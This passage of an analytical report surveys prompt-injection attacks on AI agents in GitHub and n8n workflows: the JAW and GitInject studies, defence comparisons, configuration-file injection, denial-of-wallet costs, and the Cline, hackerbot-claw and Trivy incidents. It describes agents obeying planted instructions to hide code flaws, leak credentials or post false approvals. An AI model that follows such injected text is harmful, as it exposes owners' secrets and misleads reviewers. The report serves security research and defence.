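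One of the workflows that JAW hijacked, in the repository of the app-building tool Streamlit, starts when someone labels an issue, so it was probably triggered indirectly. The results and appendices don't show how many of the hijacked workflows an outsider could start directly and how many needed an insider. This breakdown matters to owners because a stricter caller check would protect only the workflows that outsiders can start directly.

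### What JAW found

Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 workflows from 55,684 GitHub repositories that had been active in the year before March 2026, as well as all 9,154 public templates in n8n's gallery. JAW could hijack 4,174 of the GitHub workflows and eight of the n8n templates.

After the reachability stage, JAW runs a copy of the workflow and uses a language model to write and revise the outsider's input until the attack succeeds or the attempts run out. The researchers ran these tests in private repositories with fake secrets, so they didn't attack the real projects. JAW counts an attack as successful only if it has a concrete effect, such as exposing a fake secret somewhere an outsider could read it. This is stronger evidence than a judgement based on the workflow file, but the attack might still fail on the real repository, which could lack a working secret or have tighter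 permissions than the copy.

The 4,174 workflows rely on 15 widely used actions, and many share the same underlying weakness, so fixing one action could protect many projects at once. By the time of writing, the researchers had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations.

The total also depends on which models the workflows used in early 2026. The paper's examples include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models resist injection better. The replay by Nakibly and Babo supports this, although it gave each model a fixed text and one chance to respond, whereas JAW revises its text after each failure.

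JAW's reachability stage took 52 seconds per workflow on average, roughly a thousand times as long as TaintAWI's analysis. At that rate, checking all 112,568 workflows one at a time would take about 68 days. Running a workflow to trace its prompt and test its tools took another eight minutes on average and cost $0.62 in model use, but JAW did this only for workflows with a feasible path.

The eight n8n templates are about 0.09% of those examined. The paper describes two of them. One lets people query a database by chat, and JAW made it run database commands chosen by the attacker. The other is a cybersecurity assistant on Telegram, which JAW used to run commands on the computer hosting it. The paper records no defences for either, in the prompt or in the code around the agent.

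Many n8n templates don't use an agent. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,803 public templates collected by July 2026 and found n8n's AI Agent node in 34%. If JAW's sample had the same share, the eight would be about 0.26% of its templates with an agent.

Even that figure is weak evidence about the agents people actually run, because a template is only an example to copy. Someone who installs one adds their own accounts and may change the trigger or the tools. Tang and colleagues describe a public template that uses a model to sort incoming Gmail messages and save draft replies. Its exposure would depend on who can email the inbox and whether the owner changes it to send replies automatically.

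### Two estimates of 3.7%

TaintAWI found confirmed vulnerabilities in 3.7% of the workflows it examined, and JAW hijacked 3.7% of the GitHub workflows in its sample. The two studies measured different things, so the matching figures don't independently confirm each other.

| | TaintAWI | JAW |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows examined | 13,392 | 112,568 |
| How the researchers chose them | Each uses an AI action | From active repositories, with or without AI |
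| Cases found | 496 | 4,174 |
| Share | 3.70% | 3.71% |
| Who starts the run | The outsider | The outsider or an insider |
| Test of success | Manual review of the workflow | A working attack on a copy |

The difference in samples matters most. Many workflows in JAW's sample presumably run only ordinary build and test commands, so JAW's rate among workflows that call an agent must be higher than 3.7%. Fendley and colleagues don't say how many of the 112,568 workflows call an agent.

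The studies also count different kinds of harm. Most of TaintAWI's cases involve a model without tools, while JAW mainly looks for agents that can leak credentials, reach protected data or send requests to connected services. If only the 103 cases in which the model had tools are counted, TaintAWI's rate falls to 0.8% and no longer matches JAW's.

Data from Ogenrwot and colleagues make JAW's total harder to interpret. The researchers examined nearly 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found agentic workflows in 4,598 (2.3%), with about two per repository. If JAW's 55,684 repositories had been similar, they would have contained about 2,600 agentic workflows, fewer than the 4,174 that JAW hijacked.

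Several differences could explain this. JAW's sample includes only repositories with workflows, while Ogenrwot and colleagues also counted repositories without any. They excluded all repositories with fewer than 300 commits, and their method misses some agents. Fendley and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 55,684 repositories from all the active ones on GitHub, so their sample may contain an unusually high share that use agents. If so, an outsider could hijack less than 3.7% of all GitHub workflows, but a higher share of those with agents.

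## Testing access limits in live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues run real workflows, as JAW does, but they also add defences and record how many attacks each defence stops and how much useful work it prevents. They released their framework, GitInject, in June 2026 and later revised the paper.

### A new repository for every run

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, adds the workflow and its secrets, and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks for evidence of success, such as a credential in a public comment, and deletes the repository. Some attacks are meant only to make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw, so they leave no such evidence. A language model judges the reviews in these cases, and the researchers check every verdict by hand.

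The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which use agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline). Not every attack applies to every workflow, so they ran 23 tests, each repeated five times per model. In fifteen tests, the attack succeeded against at least one model, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

The researchers switched Google's sample workflow to pull_request_target, a change that matters most for an attack that steals the project's Gemini key. In the sample as published, a run triggered from an outsider's fork would not receive the key, so the outsider could not steal it. GitHub's new default block on pull_request_target should also make the tested setup rarer.

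The Claude and Codex review workflows stayed on pull_request. Their model keys are secrets too, and by default both actions block users without write access. The researchers say their attacker submits a pull request from an outside fork, but they don't explain how it got past these two limits. Their results for Claude and Codex are good evidence of what happens once an outsider's content reaches the agent, but weaker evidence that an outsider can start either agent under default settings.

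### Instructions that arrive with the code

Coding agents look in a repository for a configuration file containing the project's standing instructions, such as how to run its tests. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. To review a pull request, a workflow usually fetches the code as it would look after merging, including any configuration file an outsider added. The agent loads that file as the owner's instructions before it starts the review, even though nobody has accepted the file. Isbarov and colleagues call this configuration-file injection.

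Six of the eleven attacks use such a file, three to steal a credential and three to hide a flaw. In one of them, the pull request adds a security module with a subtle weakness and a configuration file containing a claim that another team checks that kind of code. Claude, the reviewer, followed the file and didn't report the weakness, but did report it when the researchers removed the file.

The method also works outside GitHub. The researchers moved two of the Claude attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, where the configuration-file versions succeeded in all five runs, as they had on GitHub. When placed in the pull request's description, the same attacks failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face they stole a token in all five runs and hid the flaw in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent trusts the description as much as the configuration file, but they did not test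 this.

### What each defence stopped

The researchers tested the defences on the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and on five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or noticing missing tests. The author filter starts the agent only if GitHub lists the pull request's author as trusted, for example as a member of the organisation.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Which attacks still worked |
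|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Don't save the GitHub token where the agent works | 5 | 6 | Four that hide a flaw, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four that hide a flaw, running up the bill |
| Remove Markdown (.md) files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 | Two that use the description, running up the bill |
| Author filter | 4 | 0 | None |
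| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | All |
| The three cheaper defences (token, tools, Markdown) | 4 | 2 | One that hides a flaw using the description, running up the bill |
| The three cheaper defences plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | None |

Only the token setting had no downside. The standard checkout action normally leaves a copy of the job's GitHub token in the agent's working folder, and one line in the workflow file prevents this. Isbarov and colleagues recommend adding this line to every project that uses the action, with or without an agent.

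Stopping the agent from merging code didn't block any of the attacks, because none of them needs a merge to succeed. A misleading review may still persuade a maintainer, and a leaked credential is useful to an attacker whether or not the project accepts the code.

The author filter did best. Adding the defences that use fewer resources stopped no further attacks and caused one more ordinary task to fail, so an owner relying only on the table would use the filter alone.

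The researchers caution that the zero result follows from how they built the suite. All nine attacks come from people outside the trusted list, so a filter that works as intended will block them all. The filter does not protect against a harmful configuration file that the project merged before turning it on. The agent would also load that file during a trusted member's pull request.

The suite also leaves out indirect triggering, in which a member's request gets past a filter that checks only the member. The cheaper defences would still limit the damage in such cases. That is a reason to keep them, though the table can't show it.

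The share of ordinary tasks the filter blocks also depends on who submits the tasks in the suite. If strangers had submitted all five, the filter would have blocked them all. Most presumably came from trusted accounts, so a project that gets most of its pull requests from strangers would lose far more than one automated review in five.

### What a project gives up

If a project doesn't let newcomers trigger its AI agent, its maintainers have to review newcomers' code without the agent's help. This may be where they most want it, because they know how their regular colleagues work but have to read a newcomer's code more carefully.

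The main alternative, which the table leaves out, is to have a maintainer approve runs. This lets a project serve some strangers, but it adds a delay and takes someone's attention, and an approved run is as exposed as any other.

The protection approval gives therefore depends on how carefully the maintainer inspects the change. A maintainer who knows about configuration-file injection has a fair chance of noticing it, since a new CLAUDE.md appears in the list of changed files. Someone who looks only at the code might miss it.

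For projects that want to review strangers' work automatically, the researchers recommend combining the three cheaper defences, which stops all but two of the nine attacks. However, removing Markdown files prevents the agent from reviewing changes to documentation, and doesn't remove instructions that agents load from other kinds of file. Vendors keep adding new kinds, so a project's list of files to remove will go out of date.

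### Running up the owner's bill

One attack got past every defence in the table except the author filter. This attack, which Isbarov and colleagues call "denial of wallet", is meant to make the owner pay for long, useless runs.

GitHub allows up to 65,536 characters in a pull request's description, which is about 22,100 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Claude Code Action sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step, so the owner pays for the same description several times. A run cost $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 gave the very long answer requested in the pull request, and $0.32 when it refused.

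The attack therefore needs no successful injection. A more resistant model lowers the owner's cost per run but can't bring it to zero, because the model has to read the text before refusing. The researchers project that 100 such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of machine time, while the attacker needs only a GitHub account. A company would hardly notice that expense, but a volunteer might. The researchers calculated these figures from single runs and ignored any limits that GitHub or the model provider might impose.

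A workflow can reject very long descriptions before it calls the model, though this also rejects some legitimate ones. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that a stranger could get a project's model key suspended by repeatedly submitting content that the provider forbids.

### Whether better models make exposure matter less

One objection to measuring trigger exposure is that the problem may be temporary. If models stop following instructions in strangers' text, it will matter much less who can trigger them. The results by model support part of this objection. The table counts successful attacks of each kind, excluding those meant to run up the bill.

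| Model | Through the text of a pull request or issue | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

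Six of the nine models resisted everything in pull request and issue text. Four of those six still followed instructions in a configuration file from the same outsider, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Isbarov and colleagues attribute the gap to the harness, the software around the model. It presents the file as the owner's instructions, so the model can't tell that a stranger wrote it. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions won't solve this problem.

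The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test resisted the attacks in configuration files, which may mean training can close this gap too. But the newest Gemini model followed the instructions in both files, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

Five runs per test also leave a lot of room for error. On GitHub, every test gave the same outcome all five times. If an attack fails in all n runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) for its true success rate is

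z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96

If an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 43.4%. An attack that succeeds in all five could have a true rate as low as 56.6%. An attack that works one time in ten would fail every run in 59% of five-run experiments, yet a stranger who could start the agent 30 times would have a 96% chance of at least one success. About 380 failures in a row would be needed to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%.

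The researchers also had a model reword two of the attacks in ten ways each and ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the configuration-file versions succeeded and all the description versions failed, so at least these results don't depend on exact wording.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize fund. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

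More capable models were not reliably safer. Across 13 models, the correlation between score on a hard science test and attack success rate was −0.31, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a sample that small (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

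The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so even the most resistant model kept failing occasionally. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker can expect one success in 200 attempts. Real attackers would probably do worse than the contestants, who could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against using them to judge a deployed system's security.

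Gray Swan has repeated the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a benchmark, on which newer models do much better. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds against the model 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% against the best model from another company and 24% to 53% against most of the others.

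These rates depend on the attacks used. Claude Opus 5's rate was 2.0% in July and 4.8% on the updated benchmark in the Fable 5.1 system card. The updated version has new attacks and somewhat different test conditions.

Models' rankings can also change from one test to another. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, as reported by TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest attack success rate of the three GPT-5.6 models, at 2.94%. On the Gray Swan benchmark in July, it had the highest, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Luna was also the only model that followed any of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed. They note that small, fast models like Luna are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. The agents most open to strangers may therefore use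 some of the least resistant models.

Giving no answer blocks an attack, but it also leaves the issue unsorted. In the same replay, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer to 16.

A determined attacker can still get through. Anthropic also tested its models with an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios as the test and had 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in 36 when Anthropic added its filters for injected text. Anthropic considers this test much easier for attackers than real conditions. Without the filters, every success came from a request that Anthropic's safety classifiers had redirected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So even if an owner chooses a resistant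 model, a weaker one may still process some of the text from strangers.

Attacks through configuration files and other trusted project files still succeed in newer tests. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes instructions at the top of CLAUDE.md that steer coding agents towards software packages that don't exist. Across four widely used agents, the attack averaged 74.8% and 65.4% on two measures of success. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of repositories with poisoned files, attacks succeeded most often against Codex running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 was one of the two models that resisted every attack in GitInject's table, so that result probably depends on the attacks tested as well as the model.

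The objection is therefore strongest for an agent that uses one of the most resistant models and reads strangers' text only as material to process. It is much weaker when the harness loads strangers' files as instructions, when the owner chose a cheaper model, or when anyone can start the agent hundreds of times.

### Live runs compared with simulations

Many tests of prompt injection simulate the agent's tools. Isbarov and colleagues checked how well three such simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predict what happens in a real workflow. They compared 69 "channels", each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 channels and failed in the other 55.

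AgentDojo predicted only 4 of the 14 successful attacks and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. Because most attacks did fail, their predictions matched the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo. A simulator can therefore have a high agreement rate without detecting any successful attacks.

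The simulators missed attacks because they don't reproduce everything on a real runner. For example, a model may obey an instruction to look for a saved credential, but the simulated machine has none, so the simulator records the attack as failed. AgentDojo raised false alarms because a real runner may hide a secret or block network access that the simulation allows. The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of attacks, since six of the ten in this comparison rely on things that exist only on a real runner. The researchers say that none of the three simulators was designed for this purpose.

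Live testing also showed that outsiders couldn't exploit one apparent vulnerability. The researchers tested a workflow in which Claude automatically repairs failing tests. From the repository owner's account, the attack worked in all five runs and made Claude attach a release label to unreviewed code. From an outside fork, the workflow never started, because it checks for information that GitHub doesn't supply for forks. The researchers dropped the attack from their results, but a simulator without that rule would have reported a serious vulnerability.

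## Attacks carried out on agents in software pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues ran their attacks in temporary repositories that nobody depended on. Others have used open triggers against real projects, and the best-documented case involving an agent is the attack on Cline.

### Cline's issue-triage agent

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent that developers use in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. The workflow used Claude Code Action, which blocks outside users by default, but the maintainers changed the setting to allow anyone. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude, which could run shell commands, would analyse it.

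Security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that the workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt, so a stranger could give the agent instructions just by putting them in a title. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository with his own model key, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt.

The maintainers had given the agent limited access. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code, and the only other secret it received was the model key. However, the triage workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who could run code in the triage job could tamper with that cache and steal the nightly run's publishing tokens, which could also publish Cline's main releases. GitHub later limited what untrusted runs can save to the cache, which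 addresses this route.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email, and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. By then, strangers had been able to start the agent for 50 days, including the 39 days since Khan's first report.

Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The exposed token didn't appear on the page Cline used to check its work, so the page showed no active tokens. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

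At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline says its editor extensions, which have millions of users, were never affected.

StepSecurity, which sells security tools for GitHub Actions, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. A user account had published it by hand, while earlier releases had come from an automated pipeline that npm could verify. Cline's verified pipeline didn't prevent this release because the old token still worked. The Hacker News quotes advice that maintainers who adopt verified publishing should also disable publishing with traditional tokens.

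Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline marked the release as one to avoid. The number of people who installed it is unknown, since one person may download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) quotes Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

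Cline calls the added software, OpenClaw, benign and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), found no evidence that the release exposed user data. StepSecurity's Likhith, however, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without the user's permission, because it has broad access to files and commands and keeps running in the background. The known harm does seem small, but the attacker chose what to install and could have used the same token to deliver password-stealing software to the same machines.

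### How the attacker probably got Cline's token

Michael Bargury searched public archives of GitHub activity for signs of the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports that an account with a name imitating GitHub's automation opened an issue on Cline's repository at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The issue's title contained a prompt injection aimed at the triage agent. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

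This was 12 days before Khan published anything. But Khan's test copy had been public, and the title closely resembled the ones he had tried there. Bargury infers that the attacker had been watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Khan says the account isn't his.

The table separates the documented steps from the inferred ones.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could start the agent from 21 December to 9 February | Cline's post-mortem and Khan's account | Established |
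| A stranger posted an injection aimed at the agent on 28 January | The archived issue | Established |
| The agent obeyed it | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository | Inferred |
| Someone tampered with the release workflow's cache | Unusual failures in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February | Probable |
| The npm token leaked through that workflow | Cline's explanation of how it could have happened | Inferred |
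| Someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's post-mortem | Established |
| The person who posted the issue also published the release | Bargury's reconstruction | Inferred |

The evidence of cache tampering is fairly specific, because the failed runs showed a mark left by a tool Khan had released to demonstrate this kind of tampering. Khan called the triage agent the most obvious path for the attacker, but wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) likewise notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker took the token.

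The attacker most likely stole the token through the agent. An injection attempt and signs of a tampered cache appeared within a week of each other, and the theft fits both. Any other explanation has to treat them as unrelated to it. But neither Khan nor Bargury shows a log of what Claude did with the January issue. Bargury is highly confident in his attribution, which seems too strong for the last step in the table, because the attacker could have sold the token or given it away in the three weeks between the issue and the release.

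### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows in well-known projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. StepSecurity's account of the campaign, *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), covers seven repositories. The monitoring company Datadog, one of the victims, examined the account's activity log and counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *When an AI agent came knocking*).

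The table covers the eight repositories that these two accounts describe. The attacker was an outsider to all of them.

| Repository | How the account started the run | What it controlled | AI agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | Comment on its own pull request | File names | None | Its code ran and pushed a harmless commit |
| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | Comment on its own pull request | Branch name | None | Disputed |
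| DataDog/datadog-agent | New issue | Issue text | Claude, assigning issues to teams | Claude refused twice |
| aquasecurity/trivy | Pull request | Code | None | A stolen token led to a takeover of the repository |
| ambient-code/platform | Pull request | Claude's configuration file | Claude, reviewing code | Claude refused twice |
| avelino/awesome-go | Pull request | Code | None | It stole a short-lived token with write access |
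| project-akri/akri | Comment on its own pull request | A script | None | Its code ran |
| RustPython/RustPython | Pull request | Branch name | None | Its command started but failed |

Published counts of successful attacks vary. Sharma gives "at least 4", "5" and "at least 6" of seven targets in different parts of the same post. The security company Pillar published a separate analysis, *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), and Cohen's longer report confirms that code ran in three repositories: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog's statement adds a fourth and is strong evidence, because Datadog had access to its own audit logs and no reason to exaggerate the breach. The evidence in the Microsoft case is mainly that one step took 2 minutes 38 seconds when it should have taken milliseconds. Sharma thinks the attacker's code probably ran there, while Cohen calls it unconfirmed.

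The attacker lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. At awesome-go, a software list with more than 140,000 GitHub stars, it opened six pull requests in 18 hours, and only the last two worked. At Datadog, its first command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded.

Cohen doubts that the bot worked alone. Some of its actions were too fast for a person, such as submitting changes 11 seconds after copying a repository. But someone started 10 of the 69 runs of the account's own automation by hand, in sessions that fit one person's working hours. Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and techniques and used a language model to carry out the attacks.

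The Open Source Security Foundation's 1 March advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), urged projects to run workflows only for trusted collaborators and to require a maintainer's approval for outside contributions. Akri's workflow had no such check, so any GitHub user could start it with a comment.

### How the two agents responded

The code reviewer at ambient-code had an unusually permissive setup. It ran on pull_request_target, its workflow could change the project's code, and its owners had let any user trigger it. The run's log contained a warning that this last setting had bypassed the permission check for hackerbot-claw. The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to alter the readme, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers in its review. Twelve minutes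 later, the attacker tried again with subtler instructions disguised as project policy, and Claude refused those too.

Sharma calls Claude's refusal the only defence that held in the campaign. But the workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading pull requests and issues and posting comments. If Claude had obeyed, it could have posted the false approval but couldn't have committed anything. Because Claude refused, the attack never tested these limits. The maintainers later disabled the workflow.

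The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed the instructions in such files in GitInject's tests. The newer model may be more resistant, but hackerbot-claw's first file was also less subtle, since it openly asked a reviewer to vandalise the project.

At Datadog, the attacker opened two issues within 20 minutes, aimed at the agent that assigns new issues to teams. The first told the agent to label every open issue, and the second told it to edit the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing code. The first issue also referred to defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt, which shows that the attacker had studied the target. Claude identified both attempts, and Datadog says they would not have exposed any sensitive secrets even if they had succeeded.

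Sharma doesn't list this repository. Cohen mentions the issues but interprets them as decoys or reconnaissance for the attack on Datadog's other repository. Hamsen and colleagues could read the full text and the agent's output, so their account is more reliable.

The agents refused all four attempts. By the method Isbarov and colleagues use for their results, that is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 49%, and the four attempts weren't independent. Each agent also faced only two attempts. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5.

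Attackers got their code to run in at least four of the six repositories without an agent and in neither of the two with one, but this doesn't show that agents are safer. A flawed ordinary workflow does the same thing every time, so an attacker who reads the file can work out in advance whether an attack will succeed. With an agent, the attacker has to guess how the model will respond, which favours the defender on any one attempt but matters less if the attacker can keep trying. The agents at Datadog and ambient-code also had much narrower permissions than Cline's, which could run any command.

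### Trivy, where an ordinary workflow caused the most harm

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, is a widely used vulnerability scanner. Cohen explains that its workflow loaded part of its setup from an outsider's copy of the project, and that part could contain anything. A comment in the workflow that it never executed code from pull requests was wrong. The run also had access to a token with rights across the whole organisation.

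Nineteen minutes after hackerbot-claw's code ran on 28 February, someone used the token to change Trivy's repository directly. They then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for a code editor. The extension started any AI coding tools it found on a developer's computer with permission checks turned off, and told them to collect passwords and keys. Trivy's workflow had no agent, but the attacker used the workflow to reach agents on developers' computers.

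BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) disputes that hackerbot-claw was the first attacker. The security company believes another account had probably stolen the token the day before, which would mean at least two attackers had found the same open workflow. BoostSecurity's scanner had identified the flaw on 29 November 2025, three months before either attack.

Aqua Security (2026) disclosed the breach on 1 March and later described it as the start of a longer attack. On 19 March, an attacker published a version of Trivy that stole credentials. According to BoostSecurity, the attacker also replaced 75 of the 76 versions of trivy-action, which more than 10,000 workflows refer to. BoostSecurity suspected at first that Aqua had never replaced the stolen token. According to the advisory reproduced by GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, Aqua did replace its credentials, but over several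 days, and the attacker may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.

At both Cline and Trivy, an attacker published a release after the maintainers had closed the original trigger, eight days later at Cline and about three weeks later at Trivy. Removing an open workflow stops new runs but doesn't revoke credentials that have leaked.

### Hundreds of attempts in a day

Two later campaigns show how many times one attacker can try to trigger ordinary workflows. The first, known as prt-scan, exploited `pull_request_target`. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen reported it on 2 April 2026, and Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* (2026) traced it back to 11 March. The attacker opened well over 500 pull requests, using six accounts in turn.

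Most of the pull requests came from the last account, which opened its first two minutes after it was created and more than 475 in the next 26 hours. The attacker searched for projects with the risky trigger, copied each one, and added code to a file that the project's automated tests were likely to run. Wiz believes a language model adapted the code to each project's programming language and tools in the final wave.

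Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that under 10% succeeded. Most of the successful attempts hit small hobby projects and exposed only a temporary GitHub token, but some revealed keys for cloud services. The attacker also compromised at least two npm packages that shared a maintainer, affecting 106 versions.

The attacker didn't need much skill. Wiz describes code that tried to use permissions the stolen token would rarely have, and files written for the wrong programming language. Wiz estimates that the 500 attempts still led to dozens of compromises.

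Larger projects, including Sentry and NixOS, blocked the attack. Wiz credits approval requirements for first-time contributors, workflows that only certain people could start, and conditions on which files a pull request had changed. GitHub's standard approval step doesn't apply to pull_request_target, so the projects had presumably added these approvals themselves, or the approvals held back other workflows. Restrictions on who can start a run worked here against a real attacker, which is better evidence than a test in which researchers choose both the attacks and the defences.

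The second campaign was faster. Radware, a security company, traced at least 83 posts across 61 repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. It found evidence that the attacker's code ran in two cases, so perhaps 2% of the posts worked. At that success rate, the campaign would hardly be worth doing by hand, but it makes sense for an attacker whose software writes and submits the posts.

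These campaigns didn't target agents, but opening an issue that starts an agent takes just as little effort. Prompt injection used to require more preparation, because it works better when the attacker has read the workflow and written text to suit it. But the prt-scan attacker used software to adapt code to hundreds of projects, and adapting text to hundreds of prompts is probably no harder.

### Limits of the incident record

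These cases don't show how likely an exposed agent is to be attacked. To calculate that probability, researchers would need to know how many agents could be started by strangers, for how long, and how many of those were never attacked. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fendley and colleagues tracked what happened to the vulnerable workflows they found. Dividing the number of known attacks by either study's total would mix cases from different periods and populations.

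UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* describes Cordyceps, research from June 2026 that found the same unsafe patterns in ordinary workflows across thousands of repositories. Like PromptPwnd and GitLost, two sets of weaknesses that researchers demonstrated in agents, these findings are evidence of exposure and don't show that criminals have exploited the weaknesses.

Failed attempts are the hardest to count because a company that sees its agent ignore a strange issue has little reason to announce it, and many owners never read the logs. The public knows about the two injections against Datadog's triage agent because Datadog chose to write about them. Without that post, the campaign would appear to include two attempts on agents instead of four. Nakibly and Babo's search for hidden text suggests that anyone who looks can find many attempts, but they didn't establish whether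 any of these attacks had worked on its real target.

Leaving out failed attacks makes the success rate look too high, while unnoticed thefts make attacks look rarer than they are. These errors affect different figures, so they don't cancel out in any predictable way.

Most of the reports on these campaigns come from security companies that sell products to prevent such attacks. StepSecurity's post on hackerbot-claw repeatedly advertises a tool that the company says would have blocked the attacks. Much of its evidence comes from public logs that others could check, but StepSecurity has a reason to count doubtful cases as successes, just as Cline had a reason to stress that its unauthorised release was benign. The cases also come almost entirely from public repositories, where outside researchers can see the workflow and often the attack. An attack on an agent that reads a company's email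 would leave no comparable public trace.

Even the public evidence of these attacks is incomplete. GitHub removed the hackerbot-claw account. Bargury could recover the text of the January issue on Cline's repository but not the files it pointed to. During the March attack on Trivy, the attacker deleted the discussion where people had been investigating the February breach. BoostSecurity notes that the main public archive of GitHub events doesn't record the method the attacker used to replace versions of trivy-action.

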